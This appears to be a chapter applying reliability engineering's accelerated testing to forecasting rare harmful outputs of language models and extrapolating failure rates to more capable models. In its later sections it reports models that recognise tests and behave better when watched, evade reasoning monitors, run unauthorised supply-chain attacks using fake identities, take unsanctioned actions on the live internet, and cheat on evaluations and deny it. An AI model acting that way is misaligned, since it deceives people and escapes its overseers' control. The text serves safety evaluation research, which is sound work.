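### When not to extrapolate

A test cannot support a prediction at use conditions if a mechanism that matters in use caused too few failures to estimate its activation energy and no earlier work provides a value. The same is true if the whole test was run above a temperature at which the material melts or softens. Engineers should also avoid giving a single figure when plausible assumptions lead to opposite decisions, although they can still choose the cautious decision, as Escobar and Meeker suggest for the springs.

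Analysts can still report the failures seen at the tested stress levels, and sometimes a loose upper limit on failures in use. In the two-mechanism example, 30% of the devices failed within 4,000 hours at 100 °C. If cooling does not speed up either mechanism, no more than 30% should fail in the same time at 50 °C, apart from sampling error. This limit does not depend on an activation energy, but it covers less than six months of a ten-year life.

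An honest report on that device would include the number of failures from each mechanism at each temperature and the engineers' reasons for assuming independence. It would show that the predicted share failing within ten years at 50 °C rises from 29% to 61% as the activation energy for corrosion falls from 0.5 to 0.3 eV, and that sampling error widens this range. It would also list any stresses, such as vibration, that were not included in the test.

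The report could then recommend running another 120 devices at 70 °C for a year to narrow the range. Engineers could expect about 18 corrosion failures if the activation energy is 0.3 eV, and about 9 if it is 0.5 eV.

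## Accelerated tests of language models

Developers of language models have much the same problem as engineers testing a satellite component. They want to know how often a model will fail in service, but the failures that matter most are too rare to appear in a test of practical size. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) notes that test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in service process billions a day. If 1,000 test queries produce no failures, the zero-failure formula gives a 95% upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate, which would still allow three million failures in a billion queries.

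In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues make a similar point about models with near-perfect benchmark scores, for which the difference between 99.9% and 99.999% reliability can be critical. By the same formula, demonstrating 99.9% reliability takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, and 99.999% takes about 300,000.

The methods below leave the model unchanged, as a life test does the product, and measure failures under conditions where they are more common or easier to observe.

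### Asking the same question many times

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to these probabilities, so the same query can get a different answer each time. In *greedy* sampling, the software always takes the most probable token.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful queries to five models whose developers had trained them to refuse such requests. The table shows the share of queries that produced at least one harmful answer.

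| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Asking a language model for many answers in quick succession is like running a washing machine 16 times a day. Every repetition is an ordinary use, and because each answer starts afresh, the number of answers before a failure doesn't depend on how quickly testers ask for them. Reciprocity therefore holds almost by design. The method saves time but not effort, since each model had to write more than three million answers.

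The first few attempts are also a poor guide to later ones. For a single query that fails with probability p each time, the chance of no failure in k attempts is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* why the average over many tasks falls more slowly, as a power law. A small fraction of the tasks have an extremely low p, and these dominate the trend after many attempts.

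Reliability engineers would call this a falling hazard rate. If half the queries fail with probability 0.1 per attempt and half with probability 0.001, about 5% fail on the first attempt. After 50 attempts, nearly all the queries in the first half have failed, and about 0.15% of the remaining queries fail on the next attempt.

### Forecasting the worst query

Jones and colleagues wanted to predict failures among many more queries than they had tested. They began with each query's *elicitation probability*, the probability that a randomly sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Like a measurement of degradation, it shows how close a query comes to causing a failure even when none has occurred.

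The risk in a large deployment often comes mainly from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so the forecast concerns how those grow as the number of queries rises. Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability p to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, their method assumes that, for high scores,

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set. The score that one query in n exceeds then follows from setting S equal to 1/n:

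ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.

Converting the score back to a probability gives

−ln p(n) = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a),

which is a power law in n.

In an invented example, the top 1% of 1,000 test queries have elicitation probabilities above one in a million, and the top 0.1% are above one in 10,000. A line through these two points gives the following forecast:

| Number of queries n | Elicitation probability exceeded by one query in n |
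|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 |

Each tenfold increase in n reduces −ln p by a third. A developer who saw no harmful answers in the test could therefore expect the worst of 100,000 queries to produce a harmful answer about once every 60 attempts.

As with an Arrhenius line, the forecast extends well beyond the data that determine its slope. The measured points span a factor of ten in n, and the forecast extends a further factor of 100. If the second measurement had been one in 3,200 instead of one in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been about 6% instead of 1.7%.

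Extreme value theory gives a reason to expect a straight line, and it also supplies one justification for the Weibull distribution. The highest values in large samples tend towards one of three standard distributions, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that this assumption does not guarantee a straight line. Normally distributed scores also have Gumbel extremes, but the logarithm of their survival function keeps curving downwards. The straight line is therefore partly an empirical rule, like the inverse power law for voltage.

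### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiments, Jones and colleagues used a language model to write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with each query designed to extract instructions for making the substance. They tested two of Anthropic's Claude models and the corresponding base models. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with results from much larger sets, up to about a thousand times the size.

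Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true highest elicitation probability. The next table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten. The baseline fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest.

| Quantity forecast | Line through the top ten | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
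| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one specified harmful answer, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, seems high given the paper's statement that 72% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

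The method's errors are more often overestimates, which are safer than underestimates. It underestimated the highest elicitation probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Schwarzer and Niekum attribute this tendency to overestimate to the fitting procedure, which is biased upward for almost any practical choice of sample sizes.

The last row of the table concerns the whole deployment. If each query gets one answer, the chance of at least one failure is

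1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)...(1 − pₙ),

which is the same rule that multiplies survival probabilities across failure mechanisms. A million queries with an elicitation probability of one in a million each would have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure, although none of them looks dangerous alone.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, because it can be calculated exactly from a model's token probabilities with little compute. But harmful instructions can take many other forms. Jones and colleagues allowed for this in a smaller experiment, sampling at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and searching for a keyword anywhere in the text. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 0.5.

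They also used multiple-choice questions, under many instructions to the model, to test for misaligned actions such as choosing to gain power or avoid shutdown. The average error in the highest probability was 0.05, against 0.12 for the baseline. In the cases that matter most, where the misaligned choice was never the more likely one during the test, the error rose to 0.14, against 0.18 for the baseline.

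### When the test queries miss a kind of failure

The forecast assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study cases where the distributions differ, and they acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

Small differences in wording can greatly change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had a separate model rewrite each of 309 harmful queries in 25 ways, without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the most effective rewording raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Qwen2.5-7B from 0.0002 to 0.45. A test set written in one style could therefore give a misleading forecast for users who write in another.

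Angell and colleagues found that estimates from 30% of the reworded queries predicted the worst-case risk in the other 70% well. This is a mild test of extrapolation because the second group was little more than twice as large as the first and, if they split the individual rewordings at random, as their description suggests, nearly every original query had versions in both groups.

Even when test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, a small test set can miss a rare kind of query. Schwarzer and Niekum built an example using a simulated grid in which a program had to reach a goal while avoiding traps. About 0.15% of the layouts were full of traps. A test set would contain 0.15 of these on average and a deployment set about three, so there was roughly an 82% chance that the test set would contain none and the deployment set at least one. A line fitted only to the harmless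 layouts cannot predict how the program will do on the dangerous ones.

They found the same problem when a small language model had to keep a password secret. In one illustration, the fitted line implied that the worst prompt would extract the password with a probability of about 35%, but the true figure was 93%. This resembles a masked failure mode, except that the dangerous prompts go unseen because they are rare rather than because another failure comes first.

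Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* compares the method to predicting how cold a lake is deep down from temperatures measured at shallow depths. The comparison also illustrates the risk of extrapolating, because in summer many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops sharply, and measurements taken above that layer would miss the drop.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose retraining the model so that its failures follow the line used to forecast them. In the password experiment, this reduced the forecast's squared error about sixtyfold and also made leaks much less likely. In reliability terms, retraining the model amounts to redesigning the product, so the improved forecast applies only to the retrained model.

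### Mixing a model with an unsafe variant

Jones and colleagues add queries without making the conditions harsher. A more recent method, *logit path extrapolation*, comes closer to raising the stress by blending the model with a less safe version of itself. It builds on a technique from Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* that exaggerates the difference between two models to reveal rare behaviours.

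Before a model chooses a token, it gives every candidate a score called a *logit*, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. The method averages the logits of the two models:

mixed logit = α × original logit + (1 − α) × unsafe logit.

The mixture is the original model at α = 1 and the unsafe variant at α = 0. The stress is the weight on the unsafe variant, 1 − α, so it is zero under use conditions. The researchers measure how often the mixture complies with a harmful request at values of α where compliance is common. They then fit a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate against α and extend it to α = 1. The exponential model for voltage has the same form.

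They tested the method on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, and on a variant of it with the internal direction responsible for refusals removed. For each request, they started at α = 0.95 and lowered it in steps of 0.05, with 10 answers at each step, until the mixture complied at least half the time. They then worked back towards the original model, with 13 to 100 answers at each step, and stopped when no answers complied.

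From a set of 200 harmful prompts, the researchers kept those that the original model never complied with in 100 answers. They then tested whether the method could identify which of these would produce a harmful answer in 100,000 answers. It did this as well as ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer answers.

That result measures how well the predictions rank requests. It is the probability that a request from the group with failures received a higher predicted failure rate than one from the group without, so it would be the same if every predicted rate were ten times too high. The researchers also showed forecasts for individual requests beside the measured rates, but their main result does not give a typical error in the predicted rate.

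Such errors could be large. Suppose that the true compliance rate is 40% at α = 0.6 and 4% at α = 0.7, and that the line is exactly straight, so the rate at α = 1 is 0.004%. With 100 answers at α = 0.7, a tester would expect four harmful ones but see two or fewer about 23% of the time. If the tester saw two, a line through 40% and 2% would put the original model's rate 16 times too low, because α = 1 is four times as far from 0.6 as 0.7 is, which raises the twofold error to the fourth power. Using more values of α reduces this error but does not remove it.

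### Accelerating the wrong failure

A critic raised a more basic objection in the public discussion of the method. Suppose developers want to know how often a model insults its users. The original model calls a user a numbskull once in a million answers and a buffoon once in 100,000. The unsafe variant often uses "numbskull" but almost never "buffoon".

As the weight on the unsafe variant rises, the mixture outputs "numbskull" more often, but "buffoon" becomes no more common. Extending the line back to the original model gives an insult rate of about one in a million. The true rate is 11 in a million, and ten of those 11 insults are "buffoon", a masked failure mode that the test did not accelerate. In terms of the earlier two-mechanism example, "numbskull" has a high activation energy and "buffoon" has none.

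The convexity argument applies here too, with one complication. For a single harmful answer, averaging the logits would make the log probability exactly linear in α, except that the token probabilities must still add up to one. The correction for this bends the curve downwards. If gᵢ is the log probability of harmful answer i, and wᵢ is its share of all harmful answers, the log of the total rate has the second derivative

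Σ wᵢgᵢ″ + [Σ wᵢ(gᵢ′)² − (Σ wᵢgᵢ′)²].

The first term is zero or negative, and the bracket is a variance, so it is zero or positive. The correction makes a fitted line overestimate the original model's failure rate, while variety among the harmful answers makes the line underestimate it. A curve that looks straight between α = 0.6 and 0.8 may therefore bend either way before α reaches 1.

The critic had suggested limiting how much more probable the unsafe model could make any token than a trusted model does. The method's developers called this a nice idea but said it was more relevant to importance sampling, because it is a way to choose which model to sample from. The insult example came later, and the exchange ends without an answer to it. The developers acknowledge that the straight-line relationship is empirical and may fail in other settings.

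Testers can partly check for this by reading the harmful answers at each value of α, just as reliability engineers open failed units from every stress level. If the answers change in character as α changes, a single line is inappropriate. Testers would also need a few failures from the original model to detect the buffoons. Removing a model's tendency to refuse should accelerate failures that refusal normally prevents, but there is less reason to expect it to accelerate others, such as false statements made in good faith.

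### Weighting each failure by its own acceleration factor

*Importance sampling* also draws answers from an unsafe variant, but it needs no straight line. If p(x) is the probability that the original model gives answer x, and q(x) is the probability that the unsafe one does, then

failure rate of the original = average of [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x),

where h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other, and the average is over answers from the unsafe model. If a harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely under the unsafe model, it counts for a thousandth of a failure.

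This gives each failure its own acceleration factor (AF), which testers can calculate exactly from the two models' probabilities. Engineers testing insulation have nothing comparable. The formula is correct on average as long as the unsafe model can produce every harmful answer the original can.

Angell and colleagues made unsafe variants of a model by adding a vector of adjustable strength to its internal activations. Using these variants, they matched estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. Ordinary sampling with 500 answers would have only a 5% chance of finding any failure that rare. A stronger vector produced harmful answers more often but could also increase the estimate's error, because the variant became less like the original model.

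In the comparison on Qwen 3 4B, importance sampling did worse than logit path extrapolation. The comparison may understate what importance sampling can do, because the version tested drew its answers directly from the variant without refusals, whereas Angell and colleagues searched for the strength and mixture that gave the most precise estimates.

Importance sampling does not solve the problem of the insults. If the unsafe model says "buffoon" once in a billion answers, 1,000 samples will almost certainly contain none, and the estimate will be close to one in a million. If one does appear, it counts as 10,000 failures, and the estimated probability is about 10, which is impossible. The method is correct on average only because these rare, very high estimates offset the low ones, and almost every actual test would underestimate the probability.

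Drawing half the answers from the original model would prevent the absurd estimates, but a tester would still need about 200,000 answers to see one "buffoon". Both methods also rely on an automated judge to recognise harmful answers. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could behave harmfully in ways the judge misses.

### Rare outputs in small models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) compares ways of estimating how often a random input makes a small model choose a particular token. The model always chooses its most probable token, so only the input is random.

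One group of methods applies importance sampling to the inputs, favouring those that make the target token more likely. The other, *activation extrapolation*, fits a distribution to the model's internal values or logits and uses it to calculate the probability. The main version splits each sampled set of logits into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, so a thousand samples yield a million combinations. This method assumes that the two parts are independent, which is as risky as assuming that competing failure mechanisms are independent.

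Importance sampling and activation extrapolation both did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling tended to be more accurate. Wu and Hilton remained interested in activation extrapolation because it leads to new ways of making rare outputs less likely, whereas importance sampling essentially leads back to adversarial training, in which developers find inputs that make the model fail and train it on them. Activation extrapolation also works without an example of a triggering input, which would be a considerable advantage if a dangerous behaviour's trigger were unknown.

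*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) revisited the comparison for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Parulekar and Liu report that importance sampling often finds no triggering input for the rarest tokens and returns an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not know in practice. Activation extrapolation avoids zeros but tends to overestimate the probabilities of rare events.

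Parulekar and Liu's method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If a tenth of cases pass a first threshold, a tenth of those pass a second, and so on through nine thresholds, the final event has a one-in-a-billion probability. They apply the method to the model's internal activations, so the estimate depends on how well a fitted distribution describes those activations.

When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the new method beat activation extrapolation in models with one and four layers and nearly tied with it in a two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, activation extrapolation could do better because it mostly overestimated. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release might reasonably prefer activation extrapolation for that reason.

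## Extrapolating failure rates to more capable AI models

The methods in the previous section estimate how often an existing model will fail. Developers also need to judge how often the next model will fail, but until they build it, they only have evidence from weaker models. They could treat capability as a stress by plotting past models' failure rates against their capability, fitting a line and extending it.

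### How capability differs from a stress

Engineers test under severe conditions and extrapolate to mild ones. For ordinary mistakes, AI developers would be doing much the same when they extrapolate from weaker models to stronger ones, because weaker models make more of these mistakes. But some harms require skill. A model that cannot write a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a security flaw) will not break into a well-defended network, however often testers run it. For such harms, the stronger model is the severe condition, and developers have to extrapolate upwards to a level that nobody has tested. Capability therefore resembles temperature in the lithium-ion cells described earlier, where heat sped up one kind of damage and slowed another.

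An engineer who doubts an extrapolation can also run a few units near use conditions to check it, but an extrapolation to a more capable AI model can't be checked this way until that model exists.

A more capable model is a new design, whereas a capacitor tested at a higher temperature keeps the same one. The model's developers have usually changed its training data, training methods or size, and JEDEC asks for requalification after much smaller changes. Developers also repair the faults they know about. OpenAI describes regression tests to make sure that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, resists jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) from earlier rounds of testing. A falling rate of known failures may therefore mainly show how well developers fix faults they have already found.

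There is also no counterpart to the Arrhenius model. Chemistry gives a reason to expect log life to be linear in 1/T, but no established theory predicts how a failure rate should change with capability, or which measure of capability would make the relationship linear. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined a popular measure, the length of software task, in human working time, that a model can complete with 50% success. They found that difficulty for AI models hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but rises almost linearly with log time elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If a failure rate declined steadily with underlying ability, it would level off over the 2 to 30 minute range and then drop when plotted against this measure, even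 with no change of mechanism.

A capacitor also behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, but an AI model may not. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that evaluation awareness, meaning signs that a model recognises a test, rose from 2% to 20.6% during one training run. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of runs when it doesn't recognise the test and never when it does. If it recognises 20% of tests, testers will measure a failure rate of 4%. If its successor behaves the same way but recognises 90% of tests, they will measure 0.5%. This eightfold improvement would not carry over to service.

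Fewer visible faults do not always mean that a model is more reliable. METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, found substantial situational awareness and fairly open misbehaviour in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). The openness somewhat reassured METR because it suggested that OpenAI could detect problems. METR said it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

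### A stable shape across models

Despite these differences, one dataset allows something close to the engineers' shape check. METR tests AI *agents*, which are models that work through a task in many steps using software tools, on a large collection of programming, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. It also measures or estimates how long each task takes a skilled human. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which a curve fitted to its results predicts a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures difficulty, not how long the agent runs.

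In reliability terms, task length takes the place of age, and failing the task takes the place of breaking down. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, fitted the simplest life distribution, with a constant hazard rate for each minute that a human would need. If T50 is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/T50).

Ord reasoned that a long task is a chain of subtasks, and that failing any one of them fails the whole task. Under this model, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

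Hamilton (2026) then fitted Weibull curves. The shape parameter was below 1 for every model, so the fitted hazard fell with task length. The leading models had shape parameters between 0.6 and 0.9, compared with 0.37 for humans. Larger models did not have systematically different shape parameters, but their scale parameters were much better. In February 2026, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the hazard was probably not constant.

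If the failure mechanism stayed the same across models, a single acceleration factor (AF) would convert one model's horizon into another's at every level of reliability, as in an accelerated life test. METR's early results fitted this pattern, since the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend.

Nguyen and Fithian provide better evidence than the individual fits. METR usually fits a log-logistic curve, which assumes that the logarithm of life follows a logistic distribution, and the curve's slope acts as the shape parameter. Nguyen and Fithian used results from 26 models on 228 tasks to compare fitting a separate slope for each model with fitting one slope for all of them. The shared slope predicted held-out results better on 11 of 12 measures, so much of the variation among the separate slopes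 is probably noise.

### Why a stable shape proves little

Even for one kind of product, the shape parameter can stay the same when the failure mechanism changes completely, and small samples often miss real differences. The agent data have further weaknesses. The next table compares three curves with the same 50% horizon: Ord's original model, a log-logistic curve with a slope of 1, and a Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6.

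| Task length | Success, constant hazard | Success, log-logistic | Success, Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 of T50 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 95.7% |
| 1/4 of T50 | 84% | 80% | 74% |
| T50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 × T50 | 25% | 33% | 35% |
| 4 × T50 | 6% | 20% | 20% |

The log-logistic and Weibull curves are nearly the same for long tasks, but on very short ones the Weibull failure rate is about four times as high. Hamilton compared the curves on 14 language models and found that each fitted half of them better. According to Ord, the 99% horizon from the Weibull fit is a twentieth of the log-logistic figure, and the data are not enough to tell which is right. For an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours and a Weibull shape of 0.6, the 99% horizon would be about six seconds on the Weibull curve and, by Ord's ratio, about two minutes on the log-logistic. Hamilton estimated that distinguishing the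 curves at failure rates near 0.01% would require more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, and METR's collection has 228.

The fits for individual models are also noisy. Ord was quite sure that Claude Opus 4.5 would have a more human-like shape, because its 50% horizon was long and its 80% horizon was only average. But its estimated shape was much like that of other models, which puzzled him.

Two different mechanisms can also produce almost the same curve. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a response to Ord, proposes that a long task is hard mainly because it is more likely to contain one very difficult subtask. Each task gets a number of random draws proportional to its length, and each model gets a number that reflects its ability. The model succeeds if its highest draw beats the task's highest, so

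chance of success = n_model/(n_model + n_task).

This is the log-logistic curve with a slope of 1. The fitted slopes for 14 models ranged from 0.71 to 1.13, roughly as the theory predicts. The success curve looks nearly the same whether an agent makes occasional random slips or meets a step beyond its ability, though the two problems need different remedies.

The hazard may not fall within individual tasks. Longer tasks in METR's collection tend to be harder, and tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. As with the mixed queries in the previous section, this variation can make the hazard seem to fall even if it is constant within every task.

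In METR's results, GPT-5's success rate varies widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If GPT-5 had had an even chance of success on every task, all six runs would have had the same outcome on only about 3% of tasks, instead of about two-thirds.

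Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that testing more tasks does not remove this ambiguity. If tasks differ in difficulty, a Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6 is compatible with any within-task shape of 0.6 or more, including constant and rising hazards. Running the same task repeatedly can help. When the hazard is constant, the chance that two runs of a task both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long. The equivalent task is more than twice as long if the hazard falls during the task, and less than twice as long if it rises.

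None of Zhao's main analyses of METR's data gave clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. Comparisons between runs in different batches suggested a rising hazard for five leading models in the older of two data releases, and for three of the five leading models he could test this way in the newer release. When he used only tasks that humans had been timed on, none of ten leading models showed a clear rise. His method also assumes that the spread of task difficulty is the same at every length, and that a long task behaves like a short one continued for longer. The data cannot confirm either assumption, so the direction of the hazard remains open.

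For safety purposes, the most important weakness of these curves is that they measure task failure rather than harm. An agent may fail a task without doing anything worse than leaving a bug in its code, or may succeed by breaking the rules. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the 50% horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Discarding those attempts gave an estimate of 71 hours, but the 95% interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because no data remained for several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of these figures robust.

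### A new mechanism behind an improving trend

An invented example shows how a steady improvement can hide a growing danger. Let c be a model's capability level, in units that each cut ordinary errors tenfold. A new mechanism starts out extremely rare and becomes a hundred times as common with each unit:

failure rate = 10^(−2) × 10^(−c) + 10^(−7) × 10^(2c).

| Capability c | Ordinary errors | New mechanism | Total failure rate | Share from new mechanism |
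|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.0000001 | 0.01 | 0.001% |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.00101 | 1% |
| 1.5 | 0.00032 | 0.0001 | 0.00042 | 24% |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.0011 | 91% |
| 3 | 0.00001 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Over 99.9% |

A developer with models between c = 0 and c = 1 would see the failure rate fall tenfold, along an almost straight line on a log scale. Extending that line to c = 3 gives a failure rate of 0.00001, but the true rate is 0.1, or 10,000 times higher. This is another example of the convexity result, with one negative slope and one positive.

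The total failure rate would keep falling until c reached about 1.57. By then the new mechanism would cause a third of all failures, and the next model would fail more often than the one before it.

Detecting the new mechanism from curvature in the early results would be impractical. With models at c = 0, 0.5 and 1, the middle failure rate differs by about 0.5% from the value that a straight line implies, and the developer would need more than 500,000 failures from each model for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The developer would need far fewer failures if they read each one. At c = 1, reading 300 failures would give a 95% chance of finding at least one from the new mechanism, although collecting them would take about 300,000 runs.

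The example makes the developer's task easier in one respect, because the new mechanism grows smoothly and early models show some sign of it. Some failures may instead begin at a threshold of capability, as melting begins at a certain temperature, and show no sign in models below it.

### New kinds of failure in recent models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in a simulated cybersecurity exercise to look for *supply chain attacks*, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model completed such an attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the earlier GPT-5.5. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers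 and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such activity. It said the main limitation of its results was that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs that it was in a simulation.

The rise from zero to 6.3% to 29.2% may reflect a new mechanism taking over, or the models may have become more skilled at attacks they already attempted. A model's rate of completed attacks is its attempt rate multiplied by its success rate per attempt. If all three models attempted an attack in 30% of runs, a success rate of 21% per attempt would produce Sol's figure and 97% would produce Astra's. Greater skill would then explain the whole increase, and the next model could hardly exceed 30%. If attempts are becoming more common, the rate could go much higher. Extrapolating from the completion rates cannot show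 which explanation is right. Another increase by the same factor would give 135%, which is impossible, while the same increase in the odds would give 72%.

OpenAI's own comparison of the two models suggests the opposite. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI as saying that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, compared with 0% for Astra. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely overall to violate security and safety restrictions, but that models of its class could evade the systems that monitor their written reasoning, mainly in tests that instructed them to try.

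These results don't necessarily contradict each other, since the tests covered different situations. But a single failure rate can't summarise the change from Sol to Astra, because one kind of overstepping disappeared from OpenAI's results while another became more than four times as common in AISI's.

Later in 2026, a test of ability showed a sharper jump. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), Sol failed every time, while Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, which implies a success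 rate of at least 78% in that setting with 95% confidence.

The network was easier to break into than a well-guarded real one because it had no security staff to respond, and a fault in its router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Even so, the result shows that a harm that depends on skill can go from apparently impossible to routine between one model and the next. Zero Energy measured what the models could do when told to attack, not whether they would attack without permission.

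AISI has also seen models exceed their instructions outside a simulation. In a cyber evaluation with live internet access, AISI identified 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and Sol took the other two. Counting runs is fairer than counting actions, because an agent's actions within a run are not independent. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, and Sol did so in 1 of 35. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* quotes AISI as calling the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new". AISI could not be certain when the agent understood it was acting in the real world.

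Not every kind of misbehaviour has grown with capability. AISI measured how often five models tried to cheat in its cybersecurity evaluations, by taking actions that were prohibited or outside the task's scope. The Decoder gives these rates:

| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
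| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

The OpenAI models show no clear trend. GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 11 to 17%, and the figures for both later models fall within it. But METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software setup. The two organisations used different tasks and definitions of cheating, so a steady rate on one set of tasks does not guarantee a steady rate on another. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) adds that models in AISI's tests often did not admit the cheating when questioned, so it is unsafe to use any method that relies on models' own accounts.

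The evidence for smooth trends mostly concerns success at assigned tasks, while the evidence for abrupt changes concerns hard attacks and unauthorised actions. Both patterns can occur at once, as in the invented example, where ordinary errors followed a perfectly regular trend even as failures from the new mechanism overtook them. The recent results are enough to show that a steady improvement in task success cannot be used to forecast harm, though they do not prove that Astra's attacks came from a mechanism absent in earlier models.

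### What developers can still do

Several of the precautions engineers take in accelerated life testing can be applied to AI models without a law relating capability to failure. The most useful is to classify incidents by cause, because the total number of incidents can fall while a dangerous kind becomes more common.

The test itself is often part of the cause. Anthropic reviewed four incidents in which Claude models reached real systems during cybersecurity evaluations, all built by the same outside partner. In each evaluation, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic then searched other transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged, and found no further cases of similar or worse severity. OpenAI notes that the agents in AISI's incident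 had no explicit instructions about how they could use the internet. AISI considers this a possible contributing cause.

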